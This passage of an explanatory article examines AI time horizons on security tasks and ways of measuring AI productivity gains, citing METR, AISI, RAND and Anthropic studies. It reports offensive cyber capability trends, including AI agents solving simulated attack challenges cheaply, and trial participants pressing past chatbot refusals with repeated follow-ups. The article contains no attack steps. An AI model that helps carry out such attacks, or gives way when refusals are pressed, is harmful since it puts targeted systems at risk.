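| Study | AI's budget per task | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, best models of mid-2025 | Not comparable | 50% | 6 minutes |
| AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 16 minutes |
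| Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 million tokens | 50% | 3.1 hours |
| Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 million tokens | 50% | 10.5 hours |

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. The last two rows, from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, describe the same model on the same tasks. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a token budget five times larger lengthened the horizon about as much as ten months of progress at that rate.

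With these limits, the results understate what the models can do, as AISI acknowledges. AISI keeps its token limit low to compare old and new models, and because without a limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. In a separate test on simulated company networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens.

Even with the limit, the newest models in AISI's post completed nearly all of its tasks. Only six of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Six successes out of six don't prove that an AI is reliable on long tasks, because an AI that could do only 61% of all tasks of that length would still have a 5% chance of completing six chosen at random.

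METR had the same difficulty with software. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally.

The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. If every human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that errors as large as the differences between people could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while no variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate, though. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and growth is faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not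 test this without more data.

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026 as new models came out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one earlier model is left out.

### What a longer horizon means

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting a line that could bend to the results of 26 AIs on 228 of METR's tasks. The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

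If security tasks have the same flat stretch, progress beyond Peters's six minutes would at first have looked faster than it was. But Nguyen and Fithian studied METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, and the relationship may differ in security. They don't dispute the exponential growth that METR found. They point out that human time can be a poor guide to difficulty in other fields, and METR found that it barely predicted which video-understanding tasks AI could do. AISI acknowledges that AI struggles with some security tasks that people do quickly, and that it easily completes others that people find hard.

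The choice of tasks also affects a model's measured time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed.

METR's latest update adds much longer tasks and some that software can't grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Progress on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential, but the models do worse where the work needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and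 its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark-based horizons extrapolate METR's chart from other test scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Even a gap a tenth as large would matter to a manager who planned to hand over a day's work.

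### When handing over a task saves time

A time horizon doesn't measure productivity, because it leaves out the time people must spend checking each of the AI's results and redoing the failures.

Suppose a task takes a person H minutes, checking the AI's result takes C minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the task by hand, the average time per task is

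C + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H only if

C < p × H

If an investigation takes an analyst three hours and an AI succeeds on half of such investigations, giving it to the AI saves time only if checking the result takes less than 0.5 × 180 = 90 minutes. With a 30-minute check, the average is 30 + 90 = 120 minutes, which saves 33%. If the analyst has to reread most of the logs and the check takes 100 minutes, the average is 190 minutes, which is longer than without the AI. Any time spent writing instructions also counts as check time.

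In the *GDPval* estimate for GPT-5, the limit for checking was 158 minutes and the review took 109, which left a small gain.

H has to be the time the team's own analyst would need, not the contractor's time used to estimate the horizon. An analyst who knows the network well might finish the three-hour investigation in one hour. At the same success rate, the limit for checking is then 30 minutes, so the 30-minute check saves no time. The experienced developers in METR's study, who took longer with AI on code they knew well, were in a similar position.

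The rule also assumes that the check catches every failure. Suppose it catches nine out of ten. The analyst then spends an average of 30 minutes checking and 0.45 × 180 = 81 minutes redoing work, or 111 minutes in total, and 5% of the results are wrong but go unnoticed. The 69 minutes saved per task outweigh these missed failures only if each one takes less than 69 ÷ 0.05 = 1,380 minutes, or 23 hours, to deal with. Dealing with an intruder whom the team wrongly dismissed could easily take longer.

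Security horizons are least informative about how long it takes to check an AI's work, which depends on the kind of task. A report that a program contains a weakness may come with a test that anyone can run in a few minutes. If the AI concludes that an alert is harmless, there may be no test to run, and confirming the verdict can mean repeating most of the investigation. In a capture-the-flag challenge, checking takes no time because the submitted text is either right or wrong. The horizons come mostly from tasks that take almost no time to check, while much of a SOC's work is deciding that something is harmless. An AI could therefore have a ten-hour horizon on the competition tasks and still save an analyst very little time on triage.

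### Tasks that most people never finish

A task has a human completion time only if somebody finishes it. AISI commissioned RAND, a US research organisation, to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks, and on most of the challenges almost nobody finished. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 novices and more technical participants worked on three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI chatbots, and everyone had up to eight hours. The researchers counted how many people completed each attack.

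Average and median times can hide a gain that shows up in the number of people who finish. Suppose there are 40 people in each group, with an eight-hour limit. Without AI, four finish, each in three hours. With AI, four equally able people finish in two hours, and eight others, who would not have finished without it, take seven. The finishers' average rises from 3 hours to 5.3, although AI has made nobody slower. Recording eight hours for everyone who didn't finish gives averages of 7.5 hours without AI and 7.2 with it, which makes the tool look almost useless. The median is over eight hours in both groups. Yet three times as many people finished with AI.

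On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. On the harder ones, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally too small to rule out chance. Among people who finished a challenge, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI (a 55% time saving) and technical participants 1.4 times as fast (29%). These differences could also be due to chance, and the example above shows how little we can learn from finishers' times.

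When nearly everyone in both groups fails, a count of completions misses help that gets people only part of the way. Aguirre and colleagues looked at the separate questions within each attack and found that AI helped novices most with the first ones. The chatbots' safety rules also held people back. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of these needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people got with those rules in place, which may be less than the models could have given.

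AISI also records partial progress by counting how many of 32 steps an AI completes in an attack on one of its simulated networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts, and it was the first model to complete AISI's other network, in 3 of 10. AISI leaves the networks out of its time horizons because there are only two. METR's pilot also measures partial progress. Participants gradually speed up a fine-tuning program, so everyone has a result to compare at any point in the eight hours.

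RAND later gave its challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, and needed human help only when a process hung. People using chatbots from August 2025 had mostly failed to solve the harder challenges in eight hours.

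These results can't go on a time horizon chart, because the human time for the harder challenges is unknown. It was over eight hours for nearly all of RAND's participants, but they were not experts, and an expert might have needed two hours. One agent also saved time by using progress that an earlier agent had left on the target system, so researchers need to restore the system between attempts. No one defended the systems, and an agent that needs an hour under those conditions could need much longer, or fail, if a SOC responded.

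## Do minutes saved on tasks add up to more valuable work?

An engineer whose AI tool writes code quickly will probably start writing more code, and some of it will be worth less than the work the engineer would otherwise have done. The engineer can then save a lot of time on each task while the value of the whole day's work rises only a little. Timed trials miss this shift because researchers choose the tasks in advance.

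In a note from May 2026, METR separates three measures. Uplift on old tasks is the time a person's tasks on a typical day took before AI, divided by the time the same tasks take with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks the person does on a typical day now that AI is available, whether or not each task uses it. Uplift in value compares the value of the work done on the two days.

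### Four documents and four code changes

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day, takes an hour to write a document or make a code change, and finishes four of each. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight code changes.

METR assumes that a day's work is worth the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes. Under this formula, a mix of the two is worth more than the same number of items of only one kind, and doubling both doubles the value. The day's value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 before AI to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66 with it.

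| Measure | Calculation | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 5.66 ÷ 4 | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours | 50% | 200% |

The last column uses a more extreme example, in which a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The calculations shown are for the milder case. The three measures differ more as AI's effect on the two kinds of work becomes more unequal.

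The engineer can always keep the old mix of tasks, so value rises by at least the uplift on those tasks. The old day's work takes six hours with AI. Filling the other two hours with the same mix would give 5.33 documents and 5.33 code changes, worth 33% more than before. The engineer will choose a different mix only if it is worth more.

Uplift on new tasks, by contrast, overstates the gain in value. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI, but nobody without AI would choose that mix, because six documents and six code changes also take 12 hours by hand and are worth 6 instead of 5.66. The engineer could reach 5.66 by hand in 11.3 hours, so the uplift in value is 11.3 ÷ 8, or 1.41.

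Economists know this problem from measuring inflation. Suppose a household buys four coffees and four teas a week at $1 each, and the price of tea halves. The old shopping now costs $6 instead of $8. If the household switches to four coffees and eight teas, the new shopping costs $8 and would have cost $12 at the old prices. An International Monetary Fund manual on price indices distinguishes the Laspeyres index, which prices the old basket, from the Paasche index, which prices the current one. The Laspeyres index leaves out what the household gains by switching to tea, and the Paasche index counts eight teas at the old price, when the household bought only four. METR credits the economist Konüs with showing in 1924 that the true change in the cost of living lies between the two. In the engineer's case, the hours a task takes correspond to the price in dollars.

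### When the ordering fails

In *Formal Uplift*, a companion to METR's note, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the ordering, assuming that people divide a fixed number of hours among tasks to produce the most value and that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value of the day. The first assumption requires people to know how long each task takes with AI.

People do not always know how much AI helps them, as METR's 2025 trial showed. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, and spends six hours on them and two on code changes. The day yields six documents and four code changes. Uplift on old tasks is still 33%, but uplift on new tasks is 25% (10 ÷ 8 = 1.25), and value rises 22%, to √24 ≈ 4.90. Uplift on old tasks should be the lowest of the three, but here it is the highest.

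The doubling assumption fails in a SOC, because an analyst who writes reports faster cannot order more incidents.

METR lists other ways the ordering can fail. People may spend hours on a tool that doesn't help them yet because they expect to get better at it. Employees may choose the tasks they like, or the ones their manager counts, over the most valuable ones. There is no standard way to divide a day into tasks, so two people could list different tasks for the same day and calculate different uplifts.

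### Work that people do only because it is cheap

A large speedup on new tasks can come with almost no gain in value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast by this measure.

But the academic never built websites by hand, so the website is not worth 120 hours of other work. It is presumably worth at least 4 hours, since the academic chose to spend that long making it. If it is worth 8 hours of the usual work, the value of the 40-hour week has risen by 4 hours' worth of work, or 10%.

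Some tasks seem worth doing only once AI makes them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill call these Cadillac tasks. One of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Cutting months of work to minutes felt like a huge gain, but the author had never thought the apps worth the effort before. In such cases, uplift on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any factor. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common with AI and partly explain why people feel several times as productive while national growth stays modest.

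Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each accepted code change, and Epoch used the middle estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of working days, a contributor produced changes that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier.

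Nobody could have done those days' work by hand. Epoch still treats its estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else. The estimates are also rough. For the typical code change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

### From 100,000 conversations to the US economy

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) started from Anthropic's figure of an 80% time saving, mentioned in the opening section. They calculated that AI models of that time could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity for a decade, which would roughly double the growth rate they gave for the years since 2019.

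Tamkin and McCrory started from Claude's time estimates for the 100,000 conversations and matched the conversations to job tasks in O*NET, a US database of what people in each occupation do. Claude also estimated how much of the working week each task takes. They then weighted each task by its share of working time and by the occupation's share of all US wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

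They added up the results with Hulten's theorem. In a competitive economy without distortions, the theorem gives the effect on total productivity of a small gain in one activity. It is approximately the gain multiplied by that activity's weight in the economy, and the calculation uses logarithms:

log of total gain ≈ sum over tasks of (share of wages × log of speed-up factor)

METR reconstructs Anthropic's estimate of 1.8% annual productivity growth with a short calculation. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of wages, and an 80% time saving means those tasks are done five times as fast. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5, which is 1.61, gives 0.177, which METR reports as around 17%. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.8% a year.

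The logarithm contains an assumption about how people respond when work gets cheaper. Suppose 11 of every 100 working hours go to tasks that become five times as fast:

- If people keep doing exactly the old tasks, those 11 hours shrink to 2.2, and the uplift is 100 ÷ 91.2, or 10%.
- If they keep spending 11 hours and do five times as much, the new work would have taken 89 + 55 = 144 hours by hand, an uplift of 44%.
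- Hulten's theorem also has them spending 11 hours, but values each extra piece of work less than the one before. The gain is 5 to the power 0.11, or 19%.

The 19% is 0.177 converted from a logarithm to a percentage. Cunningham and Whitfill explain that the theorem in effect assumes people do 1% more of a task when the time it takes falls by 1%. If people react much more or much less than that, the theorem gives the wrong answer. It is also an approximation for small changes, so it is less reliable for a fivefold speed-up.

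### Objections to the 1.8%

METR thinks the calculation probably overstates the gain, even though starting from the tasks people did before AI might be expected to understate it. Its reason is that O*NET's tasks are really groups of tasks. One of them covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. Claude may well write a memo from supplied material five times as fast, but people choose to bring Claude the memos it handles well, so we can't assume the same speedup for everything else in the group.

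If only a quarter of the working time in these groups goes to things that Claude speeds up fivefold, the gain is 0.0275 × 1.61 = 0.044, or about 4% over the decade instead of 18%. We also can't work out the gain from the total time spent on a group, because someone might spend as long as ever on translation but do far more casual translations, which are quick with Claude and worth little.

The main limit Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge is that they could not measure what people did outside the chat, including checking Claude's work. Their prompt asked Claude to allow for some of this time, but Claude had to guess it from the conversation. The tasks took 90 minutes by hand on average, so an 80% saving leaves 18 minutes. If users spent another 27 minutes checking and correcting, the total would be 45 minutes and the speed-up factor would be 2 instead of 5. The economy-wide gain would then fall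 from 0.177 to 0.11 × 0.69 = 0.076, less than half.

Claude's estimates of how long tasks take by hand are also uncertain. For 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude guessed too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. Its estimates for the conversations themselves were not checked this way.

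Other limits could make the estimate too low. It assumes that AI stays as good as it was in autumn 2025, although current models are already much better, and it leaves out companies that reorganise their work around AI. But it also assumes that within ten years everyone will use AI for every task in the sample, so Anthropic does not present the 1.8% as a prediction.

In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations. Multiplying each task's gain by Claude's estimated success rate cut the 1.8 points to 1.2 for the chatbot and to 1.0 for businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic also varied how easily the tasks in a job can replace one another. A SOC analyst cannot close a case with a report alone, so faster report writing helps only until the investigation becomes the bottleneck. Before adjusting for success rates, the estimate fell to between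 0.7 and 0.9 points when tasks depend on each other like this, and rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 when they can easily replace one another.

The estimate matches the earlier 1.8 points a year because the researchers counted only tasks that appeared in at least 200 of the million conversations, a cutoff they picked because it reproduced the earlier result. If they had counted every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year.

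Anthropic provides an example of the bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative as AI agents spread through the company. By August 2026, the agents that staff worked with interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half of their working week, so people began building tools to monitor the agents instead. Time savings measured only within the chat leave out the time needed to read that output.

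### What workers say about speed and value

In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. For example, METR asked how many months it would have taken to do equally valuable work without AI as they did last month, and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to replace them.

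The gap is to be expected if people have their new tasks in mind when they answer the speed question, and METR was surprised it wasn't larger. On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

METR has several reasons to doubt the size of these answers. In its 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Most respondents came from GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and METR's own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers but did not. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded both had overstated their gains.

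People in a wider range of jobs report much smaller time savings. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) covers 156 work tasks, each chosen by at least 30 respondents, and finds an average time saving of 1.9%. The saving was largest for problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8%, while ten tasks took longer, mostly ones that involved physical coordination or customer complaints. The 1.9% is an average over common work tasks, whereas Anthropic's 80% covers only tasks people had chosen to bring to Claude, so the two figures measure different things.

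### National productivity figures

US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the fastest rate since 2020, but it amounts to only about 1.2% within the quarter, and a month earlier BLS had put the annual rate at 3.6%. Growth over the year was 2.4%, revised up from the 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947.

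These figures don't show that METR's respondents are wrong. Suppose people like them earn 2% of US wages, and within a year the value of their work rose from 1.3 to 2 times what it would be without AI. By Hulten's theorem, that would add 0.02 × ln(2 ÷ 1.3), or about 0.9 percentage points, to that year's productivity growth. The 2.4% could include a gain of that size or none at all, because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI. The faster growth since 2019 doesn't settle the question, because nearly half of that period had passed before ChatGPT came out.

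They also don't refute Anthropic's 1.8%, which is a ten-year average based on the assumption that everyone eventually adopts AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), says that technologies of this kind usually become better and cheaper first, then firms adopt them widely, and only after that does national productivity measurably rise.

Similarly, strong national productivity growth does not prove that AI saves time. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a small set of industries accounts for most of the pickup in productivity growth since late 2022. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the overall pickup.

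*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more sceptical still. It uses total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain. Adjusted for how intensively firms used their existing workers and machines, this grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. If that is right, most of that growth in output per hour came from something other than better technology. But the figure covers the whole economy, and real savings in a few occupations could coexist with losses elsewhere.

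Work can also lose market value when AI makes it easy to produce. According to Fortune (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis argue that when AI lets anyone produce marketing material with a keystroke, customers pay less for it and the gain disappears from the statistics. That is clearly true of a firm's revenue per worker, but BLS adjusts output for price changes, so a lower price should not by itself erase the gain if price indices record the drop. They can hardly record it when a company uses a chatbot to make something it used to buy.

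A company doesn't sell the incident reports its security operations center (SOC) writes, so when analysts write them faster, national output per hour rises only if the company sells more or sells the same amount with fewer hours of work.
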